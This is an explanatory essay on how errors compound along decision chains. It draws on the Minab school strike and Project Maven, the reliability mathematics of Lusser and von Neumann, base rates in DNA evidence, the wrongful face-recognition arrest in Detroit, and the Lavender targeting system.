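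Nearly everyone in the chain could say their own part had worked. The analyst saw and recorded that the base had become a school. Officers at Central Command produced good coordinates for the building they had been given, and the missiles flew to those coordinates. Palantir could say that its software had handled the data it received. A military lawyer reviewing the target would have seen the same outdated label, so a legal review based on it would not have exposed the mistake, as Just Security notes.

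The Defense Intelligence Agency has a weaker case because its entry was wrong, though a spokesperson said its analysts carry out thorough analysis. Like the mistyped label on the courier's parcel, the entry introduced an error that carried through the later links.

On paper, many people were responsible for catching the error. American doctrine requires that target data be current and that officers review intelligence from all sources rather than accept an inherited label. Just Security concludes that the targeting officers, the lawyers and the commander shared this duty. A separate procedure, called target vetting, tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether Central Command used it. If so many people shared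 the duty and some of them thought the software was doing the check, it could easily go undone.

The check would have taken little effort, since one recent satellite image or an internet search would probably have been enough. There was also plenty of time, because the correct information had been in a separate tool for about seven years.

We can't infer from a single strike how often such links fail, but there had been warnings. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems with the target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the White House's claim that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first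 38 days of the war, all of them legitimate. The New York Times and others found destroyed civilian buildings. No figure has been published for how many of those 13,000 entries were out of date, so nobody outside the military can check the premise that this link rarely fails, and the known problems with the database give little reason to assume it.

### What is established about the strike

Some of the evidence for this account is public. Satellite images show a school where the database listed a base. Bellingcat, a group that analyses public images and video, worked out the location of footage showing a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring naval facility on the same day. Weapons experts who examined photographs of fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile.

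The account of what went wrong inside the military depends much more on unnamed officials. Several news organisations have reported the outdated label, which makes it fairly secure, although they may have spoken to some of the same people. The 2019 note has similar support. An official described it to the Associated Press, and it also appears in the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg investigations. The claim that staff expected Maven to flag bad data is less well supported, because only Bloomberg has reported it.

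The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its own report. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to an official quoted by Egypt Independent. In July, members of Congress demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth had said that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". In October, Bloomberg reported that his advisers had told staff to expect nothing before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report had still not been published in early December. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

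The United States has not formally accepted blame either. As of June, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard base. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran and said months later, "I don't think it was us."

### Human error, AI or a bad process

Albergotti published the earliest detailed defence of the software in March. Former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said that human analysts had caused the disaster by missing changes in satellite images and overlooking public information. They added that an AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake because it can take in far more material than people can. Officials had also told reporters that an AI system was unlikely to have caused the error.

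Later reporting supports the first half of this claim. The outdated entry was a human failure that began years before the war. The second half is a guess about what AI would have done if it had been given the right images. Bloomberg reported six months later that Maven had been in use and had flagged nothing, but nobody has said publicly whether it had access to the 2019 note or to recent pictures of the school.

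In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI goes too far, because the officials named several other causes and a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident was still under investigation. The officials were also describing how staff used AI, letting software compress hours of checking into minutes. That account is compatible with much of what Albergotti's sources had said.

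In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that the military's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed with or without AI, and that asking whether AI is to blame is the wrong question. The previous administration had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and the current one eliminated their positions. In Crootof's view, AI repeats old mistakes faster and makes them seem more certain than they are, and human reviewers may not catch them because people tend to defer to machines. Good design could address most of these problems, but only if the institution wants it to.

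This explanation is persuasive because it accounts for why the military made the same kind of mistake in Belgrade, long before Maven existed. It also matches the view of Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

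But an explanation that would fit any tool doesn't show how much this one contributed. Suppose Central Command could have prepared only 300 targets for the first day without Maven. The school might have been far enough down the list for someone to recheck it, or it might have been among the first 300. AI could therefore have made the strike more likely without making an error, by letting the military act on more of its old records at once. To find out, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed for the building, who looked at it, and for how long. The public evidence supports the outdated entry and the missing check as causes, but it doesn't show how large a role the software played.

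### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

One strike also can't show whether AI makes targeting better or worse in general. To investigate that, Airwars and the news site The Intercept examined earlier US strikes in Somalia, where American forces had been fighting the militant group al-Shabaab for years. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase that housed US special forces. Airwars compared its records for the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, and the table adds the deaths per strike.

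| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If each strike had killed as many people on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

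The change in the share of harmful strikes is uncertain because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If harm had been equally common in both periods, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. The figures also count alleged strikes and minimum deaths, so better reporting from Somalia in the later years could have raised them.

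Even if the change is real, Maven was one of several things that were new. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Under the previous rules, the military needed near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. In the designated areas it needed only "reasonable certainty", according to Good Morning America. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could raise civilian deaths even without AI.

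The timing counts against Maven as the main cause. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that reported air strikes increased dramatically after the March directive. If so, the rise began before the software arrived, and the "before" column already includes some of it.

The rules for protecting civilians may not have changed much. Two defence officials told VOA in 2017 that the rules would not be loosened, and Airwars reported that General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, said he would keep the near-certainty standard. If he did, looser rules would be a poor explanation for the higher toll per strike. But Waldhauser no longer needed White House approval to order strikes, and that alone might explain why there were so many more of them.

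To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare strikes that used Maven with others that took place under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Intercept concedes that without this information, drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible", but points out that there is no evidence for the claim that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. When asked about the findings, Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures can't show whether Maven protected civilians or made things worse.

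## How errors combine along a chain

In Belgrade and Minab, one bad record was enough to send accurate weapons to the wrong building. Most chains fail less dramatically. Each link is occasionally wrong, and someone has to work out how often that makes the whole chain wrong.

The usual way to estimate the accuracy of a chain is to multiply the accuracies of its links. Suppose each link is right 99% of the time when its input is correct. Of 1,000 cases, the first link gets 990 right, and the second gets 99% of those right, which leaves about 980. About 904 cases are still right after ten links (0.99^10), and about 366 after a hundred (0.99^100).

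### The product rule

If a system needs every one of its parts, its reliability is the product of theirs. Engineers call this Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on the V-1, the flying bomb Germany used in the Second World War. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, report that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launching pad or came down in the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Lusser worked out the law after these failures. Rausand and Haugen, in *History of Risk Assessment*, credit both Lusser and Erich Pieruschka.

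Some details of the story are doubtful. Høyland and Rausand say Lusser arrived as a consultant to Wernher von Braun's team, but Lusser had helped design the V-1 at the aircraft maker Fieseler, and von Braun led the rival V-2 rocket. Lusser traced the V-1's main flaw to an undersized wing spar. The missile that inspired the rule may therefore have failed more because of one weak part than because of many small risks.

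According to a textbook footnote on the website Technocrazed, the designers first assumed that a chain was exactly as strong as its weakest link, and then that its reliability was the average of its links' reliabilities, before they tried multiplying them. For nine links at 99.9% and one at 95%, the average is 99.4%, which is impossible because a chain that needs the 95% link can't be right more often than that link is. The weakest-link rule gives 95%, close to the product of 94.1%. But it is badly wrong for a hundred links at 99%, where it gives 99% and the product is 36.6%.

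*Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952) applied the product rule to missiles. If each component is 99% reliable, a missile with 50 components works 60% of the time, and one with 300 works 5% of the time. For a missile to fail no more than 5% of the time, each component can fail at most about 1% of the time if there are five components, and about 0.1% of the time if there are 50. The V-2 had about 30,000 parts and worked in 75 to 80% of its combat launches. If every part had been essential and all were equally reliable, each would have failed less than once in 100,000 flights.

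Even so, the V-2's parts alone did not determine how well it worked. Americans fired 68 captured V-2s after the war, with help from German specialists, and only 32 succeeded. The design was the same, so the difference probably came from things like storage, handling and practice.

### Whether the errors have to be independent

People often state the product rule on the condition that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for making AI agents more reliable, applies the rule to steps "with statistically independent errors", meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) calls independence an idealised assumption and points out that one outage can make several steps fail together. Independence is enough to make the rule exact, but the rule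 can also be exact when errors are related.

The reason is the chain rule of probability. For two links,

P(both right) = P(first right) × P(second right, given that the first was right).

A chain's accuracy can be found by counting, without assuming anything about how the links' errors are related. If the first link is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and the second is right in 925 of those 950, then both are right in 925 of the 1,000. In a longer chain, each new link is counted only over the cases that every earlier link got right.

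Clean-input accuracy measures how often a component is right when its input is correct. Multiplying these accuracies along a chain gives the exact probability that every component was right, provided that each was tested on correct inputs like those it receives in the chain.

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 handwritten forms, 100 of them smudged. One clerk reads the patient's name. A second clerk reads the date of birth on the same form and uses it with the name to find the patient's file. Each clerk reads every clear form correctly and half of the smudged ones, and among the smudged forms, one clerk's errors are independent of the other's. Across all 1,000 forms, their errors are still related, because both clerks make errors only on smudged forms.

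If a tester gives each clerk all 1,000 forms, and gives the second clerk the correct name every time, both score 95%. Multiplying the two scores gives 90.25%, which is too low. The first clerk gets 950 forms right, 900 clear and 50 smudged. The second clerk then gets the 900 clear forms and half of the 50 smudged ones right, for a total of 925. The second clerk's accuracy on forms that arrive with a correct name is therefore 925 out of 950, or 97.4%, and multiplying 95% by that figure gives the true answer, 92.5%. If the tester had used only clear forms for the second clerk, the score would have been 100% and the product 95%, which is too high. The clerks' errors were equally related in all three calculations, and only the choice of test forms for the second clerk made the answer right or wrong.

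Missile engineers had trouble meeting this condition because a component that passed in the laboratory would be exposed to heat, shock and vibration together in flight. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability* (1954) concluded that no practical set of laboratory tests could reproduce this combination, and recommended estimating the whole missile's reliability from test flights.

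### Limits that hold however the errors are related

Often the only figures available come from separate tests, like the two 95% scores above, and nobody knows how the errors are related. The scores still limit the chain's possible accuracy.

Suppose testers give each of ten links the same 1,000 cases, always with a correct input, and each link gets ten of them wrong. At worst, no two links fail on the same case, so every link is right on 900 cases. At best, all ten links fail on the same ten cases, so every link is right on 990. The chance that every link is right on a given case is therefore between 90% and 99%.

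For links with accuracies *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the general form is

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(every link right) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ).

The upper limit on the chain's accuracy is the accuracy of its least accurate link. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the links' failure rates, because there can't be more spoiled cases than failures. For the two clerks, the limits are 90% and 95%, and the true figure is 92.5%. For a hundred links that are each 99% accurate, the limits are 0% and 99%, a range too wide to be much use.

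The lower limit is still useful for short chains. If each of ten links fails at most 0.5% of the time, all ten will be right together at least 95% of the time, however their failures are related.

Independent errors put the ten-link chain at 90.4%, very near the bottom of its range. If the errors are related in some way, the true figure could be at most 0.4 percentage points lower, but it could be 8.6 points higher. In a chain that needs every link, failures with a shared cause tend to help, because they spoil the same cases again instead of new ones. (With duplicate parts that back each other up, a shared cause does the opposite.)

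### When the whole does better than the product

The product is the chance that every link was right, but people want a right final result, and they sometimes get one even when a link fails.

One reason is that the system may not have needed the link. In the 1950s Lusser worked with von Braun again, in Huntsville, Alabama, and concluded that a spacecraft complex enough to reach the Moon would be too unreliable. Von Braun's colleagues built the Saturn rockets there anyway. Rees (1965) recalls in *Reliability of the Saturn Class Vehicles* that before the first Saturn I flew, a contractor calculated a reliability of about 0.766 for the rocket's one-stage version. By July 1965, the Saturn I had launched nine times and succeeded every time.

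On the sixth flight, a gearbox failure shut down one of the eight engines in the rocket's first stage. The rocket still reached the proper orbit, as it was designed to do with seven engines. If each engine works 99% of the time (an invented figure) and failures are independent, all eight work on 92.3% of flights, but at least seven work on 99.7%. Unlike the chain rule, this calculation requires independence. The spare engine also made other parts essential. Rees says the mission would have failed if sensors had not shut the engine down properly or if the guidance system had not corrected the course.

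The nine successes are limited evidence against the contractor's figure. A rocket with a reliability of 0.766 would succeed nine times in a row about 9% of the time, and the later flights had a second stage that the figure did not cover. Rees did not think the record proved a reliability of 100% either. The contractor had at first used typical failure rates for electronic parts because it lacked data on the rocket's own parts, and NASA's engineers showed that many of the rocket's parts had much better records. Multiplying component reliabilities can therefore give too low a figure for the whole system when the component figures are too low.

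Errors can also cancel. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, considered a memory cell that holds a yes or a no and has a small probability ε of flipping at each cycle. A second flip undoes the first. If the cell starts out right, its chance of being right after *s* cycles is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*s*.

With ε at 1%, the cell gets through 100 cycles without an error only 36.6% of the time, but a second error can reverse the first, so the cell is right 56.6% of the time after 100 cycles. This gain is nearly worthless, because a coin toss would be right half the time. Von Neumann described such a cell as tending towards irrelevance, since its contents depend less and less on what someone stored in it. When there are thousands of possible wrong answers instead of one, a second error will rarely restore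 the right answer.

### Errors that later steps repair

Deliberate repair is much more valuable. A postal worker may notice that a postcode doesn't match the town, or a program may reject a date in the wrong format and prompt the user to re-enter it. In a simple model of how much this can matter, each step introduces an error into 1% of the cases that are still right and repairs 20% of the cases that are wrong.

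Of 1,000 cases, ten are wrong after the first step. The second step repairs two of those and adds about ten more, so 18 are wrong. After the third step, 24 are wrong. The number rises more slowly with each step because each one repairs more errors than the last. It levels off at about 48 wrong cases, when each step repairs between nine and ten of them and spoils as many of the other 952.

If *e* is the share of right cases that go wrong at each step and *r* is the share of wrong cases that get repaired, the long-run share in error is

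*e* / (*e* + *r*) = 0.01 / 0.21 ≈ 4.8%.

Without repair, the long-run share of cases that are wrong would be 100%. In von Neumann's memory cell, a flip is as likely to correct an error as to cause one, so *r* equals *e* and the long-run share is 50%. The table gives the share of cases that are right after different numbers of steps, when each step makes errors 1% of the time.

| Steps | No repair | Repair only by chance (1%) | Repair of 20% per step |
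|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.0% | 95.2% |

With steady repair, the length of the chain hardly matters. By the formula, halving the error rate has exactly the same long-run effect as doubling the repair rate, and either change reduces the share in error to 2.4%. A buyer who knows a component's error rate but not the repair rate therefore can't work out how accurate the system will be.

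The model is optimistic in assuming that an old error has the same 20% chance of repair as a new one. In practice, people build on an error, and it can become harder to see. The outdated entry for the school in Minab remained after several reviews of the building. Von Neumann saw a similar danger in machines whose outputs feed back into their inputs, because they can in effect store and perpetuate their mistakes. Gács (1986), writing about reliable computation, points out that stored information decays unless something actively maintains it.

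### Steps that nobody can undo

Correcting an error also takes time, and some actions don't allow any. Time's *Quiet Rocketman* describes a countdown when it was already too late to change the instructions that would control the rocket's course after liftoff. Each second of delay would have put the rocket 17 miles off at the distance of the Moon.

Some actions, such as launching a missile or deleting a file that has no backup, are irreversible, so later steps cannot correct an error present when they happen. If a long task ends with one such action, the model still gives 95.2%, because earlier steps can repair errors before it. Suppose instead that a task has ten irreversible actions, each after 50 ordinary steps, and that any one of them ruins the case if something is wrong at the time. The product rule then applies to whole stretches of work instead of single steps. About 95.2% of cases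 survive the first action, 95.2% of those survive the second, and only 61% survive all ten.

The benefit of a check depends heavily on when it happens. A check that caught and corrected half of the remaining errors just before each irreversible action would raise the 61% to 79%. The same check just after each action would be too late to save any of the ruined cases.

Even if only a small share of errors are permanent, nearly every case ends in a permanent error in a long enough chain. If nine errors in ten are repairable as before but the tenth is permanent, 86.9% of cases are right after 100 steps, compared with 95.2% when every error is repairable. After 1,000 steps, 36.7% are right.

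Trying to recover from an apparent failure can itself cause an error. If a program sends a bank a payment request and gets no answer, it might try again. If the first payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, the customer pays twice. Morris and colleagues therefore describe retries in their system as safe only if certain actions are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, unlike turning it up by two degrees.

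### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

So far we have assumed that reliable repairs come from outside the model. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, von Neumann showed that a machine could control its errors even when the parts that do the repairing are as unreliable as the rest.

His simplest method is a vote. Three copies of a machine do the same job, and a further part, which he called a majority organ, passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority organ itself malfunctions with probability ε and passes on the opposite answer. The result is therefore wrong with probability

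ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If three copies of a component are each wrong 5% of the time, and the majority organ that takes their vote malfunctions 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.7% of the time. Putting three such results to another vote reduces the error to about 1.1%, and further rounds bring it close to 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last majority organ still malfunctions that often and nothing after it corrects the mistake. If majority organs malfunction at least one time in six, voting fails altogether, and repeated rounds move the error rate towards 50%.

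Voting at every stage also requires an absurd number of parts. To protect any given machine this way, von Neumann needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and the number of parts roughly tripled with each step in the chain. He calculated that a 160-step calculation would need about 2 × 10^76 parts, somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

He therefore proposed a second method, which he called multiplexing. Each yes or no travels on a bundle of thousands of lines instead of one. If at least 93% of the lines are active, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are, it means no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, further parts compare lines and push the bundle back towards the answer most lines carry. No single part determines the final answer, so the final error can be far smaller than that of any part.

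This method works only if the parts fail less than 1.07% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann estimated that a bundle of 1,000 lines would malfunction in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in two or three out of ten billion. To run for eight hours between errors, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 lines in place of each original line. He judged this impractical with the technology of the time, though perhaps not for the human nervous system.

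The result also depends on several conditions. Von Neumann assumed that each part fails independently of the others and always at the same rate, though he called the constant rate "unrealistic". The lines have to be shuffled between stages so that errors do not keep coinciding. The machine also has to start with mostly correct information, because the repair pushes the bundle towards the majority value even when that value is wrong. Something similar happened before the Belgrade bombing, when several databases agreed on the embassy's old address.

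Engineers have used the idea on a much smaller scale. Rees reports that the Saturn rockets' electrical systems relied heavily on triple circuits that voted. Tripling the stabilised platform used for guidance wasn't feasible, so NASA used equipment in the Apollo spacecraft as a backup. Patel and colleagues propose having several language models carry out each step of an agent's task and vote on the answer, and they too begin by assuming independent errors.

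### What "overstates" means exactly

No mathematical law makes a system less accurate than its parts, then. What does hold, for any component in any system, is a simple piece of bookkeeping:

end-to-end accuracy = component accuracy − spoiled cases + rescued cases.

A case is spoiled if the component got it right but the final result was wrong, and rescued if the component got it wrong but the final result was right. In the courier example from the first section, wrong labels spoiled about 3% of all parcels and none of the lost parcels were rescued, so the courier's 99.9% accuracy became 96.9% for the whole system. A component's accuracy overstates the system's exactly when spoiled cases outnumber rescued ones. If the final result can't be right unless the component is right, no cases are rescued, and the system can be at most as accurate as the component.

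The more accurate a component is, the less the rest of the system can improve on it, and the fewer failures elsewhere it takes to make the system less accurate than the component. If a component is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, the rest of the system can correct only one case but can spoil 999. If it is right in 600, the rest of the system can correct 400, and a good system could easily be more accurate than the component alone.

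## When the inputs differ from the test, and when errors are multiplied by volume

So far each component has had one fixed accuracy, such as 95% or 99.9%. That figure is an average over the cases in a test. The component can do much worse in use because the cases are harder than those in the test, or because the thing it looks for is rarer. Even if it does no worse, a small error rate over enough cases adds up to many errors.

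### Base rates

The base rate is the share of examined cases that contain what a detector is looking for. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and the detector finds 99% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of 100,000 cases, 100 are true, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are right.

The detector classifies about 99% of the 100,000 cases correctly, because it rightly leaves most of them alone. Only 100 are true cases, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct 99.9% of the time and still be useless. Making this detector more sensitive would hardly increase the share of its alarms that are right. That share would be 9.1% even if it found all 100 true cases. Halving its false alarms instead would raise the share to 16.5%.

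| How common true cases are | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The detector is the same in every row of the table. If its maker tested it on equal numbers of true and false cases, 99% of its alarms in the test were right. A buyer who expects the same in use is assuming the mix of cases in the top row, but the actual mix may be the one in the fourth.

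In medicine, a test's positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are right. Teaching notes from the University of Washington's *Summer Institute in Statistical Genetics* point out that laboratories can measure a test's false positive and false negative rates, but its predictive value depends on how common the disease is, which varies with factors such as ethnic group and occupation. The maker of a test can therefore publish accurate error rates without knowing how often a positive result will be right.

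An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be useful, because true cases are about 90 times as common in the group it flags as they were before. Running a second test on that group, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, would leave 98 true alarms and ten false ones. But if the same odd feature sets off both tests, the second will repeat most of the false alarms.

### DNA evidence

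When a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, two different things can make the report misleading. Another person may happen to have the same DNA profile, and the chance of this is the random match probability, often one in a billion. Or the two profiles may in fact differ, and the laboratory reports a match by mistake. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, showed how the two chances combine. If the laboratory always reports a true match, a reported match multiplies the odds that the suspect is the source of the sample by

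1 / (*m* + *f* × (1 − *m*)),

where *m* is the random match probability and *f* is the probability that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ.

With *m* at one in a billion and *f* at one in 1,000, the multiplier is almost exactly 1,000. If *m* were one in a million, the multiplier would be 999. Making the profile a thousand times rarer barely raises the multiplier because nearly all the false matches come from the laboratory.

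When a match multiplies the odds that the suspect is the source by 1,000, the final odds still depend on the odds before the test. If 1,001 people could have left the sample, one of them did, and nothing else distinguishes them, a laboratory that tested them all would report one true match and, on average, one false one. A match with any particular person would be as likely to be false as true. The table gives the odds that the suspect is the source, which Thompson and colleagues calculated for a random match probability of one in a billion.

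| Chance of a false report | Other evidence already makes it 2 to 1 | Almost no other evidence (1 to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 billion to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

The middle column describes a typical sexual assault case, in which police already have a suspect and DNA tests clear about a third of those suspects. Laboratory error matters little in such cases. The last column describes a "cold hit", in which police find the suspect by searching a database. Thompson and colleagues warn against the "false positive fallacy", the assumption that if a laboratory falsely reports a match 1% of the time, a reported match is 99% certain to be true. In a cold hit with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, it would be only about 9% certain, like an alarm from the detector above.

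Laboratory errors have produced false DNA matches. Philadelphia's police laboratory swapped the reference samples of a defendant and a victim, then reported that bloodstains on the victim's clothes could have come from the defendant. The blood was the victim's own. In 1993, an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the rapist's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. He was sentenced to 3,000 years and served about four before further tests cleared him.

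Nobody knew how often this happened, though commentators estimated the rate of false matches at between one in 100 and one in 1,000. Laboratories tested their analysts, but usually with few samples, which could be easier than real ones, and the analysts knew they were being tested. Courts often refused to hear DNA evidence without a valid random match probability, but Thompson and colleagues found none that had refused it for lack of a valid error rate, even though error was the larger risk.

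One proposal was to send every American DNA laboratory two disguised test cases a year, at a total cost of between $450,000 and about $3 million. The researchers who tried this on a small scale recommended postponing it. With 150 laboratories, a year of testing would have produced 300 results. Even if none was a false match, they would show with 95% confidence only that the false-match rate was below about one in 100. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take a century at that pace.

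The Netherlands Forensic Institute later published a broader measure, a count of its own quality failures from 2008 to 2012. Such a count can include only the failures that somebody noticed. Contamination and human error were the most common causes in the laboratory. The institute caught most of the known contaminations before issuing a report, but in a few cases it discovered a serious error only afterwards.

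The US National Research Council argued in 1996 that the best safeguard against a false match is to let the defence test the sample again. If two independent tests each have a one-in-100 chance of a false match, the chance that both go wrong is one in 10,000. But the first test uses up some samples, contamination can happen before anyone divides the sample, and a second analyst might misread a mixture like the one in Durham's case the same way the first did.

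Peter Donnelly and Richard Friedman made a more fundamental objection, that the relevant number is not the average error rate but the chance of an error that would produce a false match in the particular case. A database search makes some of these errors much less likely, because laboratories usually test the crime sample and the suspect's sample at different times, and often in different places, so the two are hard to swap. Thompson and colleagues accept this. The objection is sound, so the bottom rows of the table probably overstate the danger in many cold hits. But it doesn't provide a better number, and a jury that hears only "one in a billion" will in effect treat the chance of error as zero.

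### Face recognition on good photographs

The US standards institute NIST runs the best-known tests of face recognition. Developers submit software, and NIST measures how well it finds a person in a large collection of photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company, announced in August that it had come first in most of the latest tests, including searches of mugshots from 12 million people, but it gave no error rate. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that software from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in 0.15% of searches.

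These remarkable results come mainly from good photographs. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a main test set of 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs and three smaller, less controlled sets. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and cautions about recognition in other circumstances.

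Measured accuracy depends on the photographs as well as the software. When NIST (2021) removed photographs that should never have been in the test, the measured miss rate fell for every algorithm, though nobody had changed the software. Most of the removed images were profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, or pictures hanging on the wall behind the person. NIST was right to remove them because it wanted to know how well the software handles frontal mugshots, but a detective with only one blurred frame from a shop's camera can't replace it with a better picture.

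The miss rate also covers only searches for people who are in the collection. NIST distinguishes between identification, in which the software reports only faces above a set level of similarity, and investigation, in which it lists the most similar faces however weak the resemblance. Suppose police run 1,000 investigative searches with perfect images, and the culprit's photograph is in the collection in 600 of them. Software with a miss rate of 0.15% will list the culprit in about 599 of those 600. In the other 400 searches, every face on the list belongs to someone else. Similarity scores can help an examiner judge whether the culprit is in the collection, but they help less when the image is poor.

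False matches also increase with the size of the collection. If the software had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching two strangers, a search of 12 million people would return about 12 false matches. To limit false matches to one search in 1,000, the chance for each pair would have to be about one in 12 billion.

### An arrest in Detroit

In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The police later arrested Robert Williams, who had not been there. The records in the lawsuit *Williams v. City of Detroit* document the case step by step.

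The first image was a frame from the shop's security video. It showed a poorly lit man in a baseball cap who, according to Williams's complaint, never looked straight at the camera. In March 2019, an examiner with the Michigan State Police searched a database with this image, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The report sent back to Detroit had a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. It described the match as only an investigative lead, which did not give probable cause for an arrest.

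A detective then put the photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor, who chose Williams. She had not seen the theft but had watched the video that had supplied the image. The check was circular, as in Belgrade. The software had picked Williams because his photograph resembled the man in the frame, so another person comparing six faces with that footage would be likely to pick him too.

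The detective used the line-up to get an arrest warrant. In his complaint, Williams accuses the detective of leaving out facts that the magistrate needed, including that the witness had never seen the thief in person. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the case. The city settled in 2024 for $300,000, and its police agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

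Better software might have ranked someone else higher. But if the thief's photograph was not in the database, no software could have found him, and a better match would only have been someone who looked more like him. The inputs were very different from NIST's mugshots, and the people who received the result treated it as stronger evidence than its cover sheet allowed.

In 2020, James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the technology would misidentify people about 96% of the time if his officers relied on it alone. His estimate was off the cuff, but he ran a department that used the software. It is far higher than 0.15%, though both figures could be roughly right, because the 0.15% applies to mugshots of people known to be in the collection and the 96% applies to street crime. Detroit police are known to have wrongly arrested at least two other people, Michael Oliver and Porcha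 Woodruff, after face recognition matches. These three cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because a wrongful arrest comes to light only when somebody can show that it was wrong.

### Lavender

The accuracy reported for Lavender, an Israeli military system that processes intelligence on people in Gaza, is easy to misread. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They said that in the war's first weeks the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that it was wrong in about 10% of cases.

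Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who have written a legal and technical study of the system, describe how it is thought to work in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The system starts with data on a small number of confirmed militants, then measures how closely everyone else's data resembles theirs. Each person gets a score from 1 to 100, and those above a chosen threshold become potential targets. This method is called positive-unlabelled learning because the only labelled examples are confirmed militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, and some of them may be militants too.

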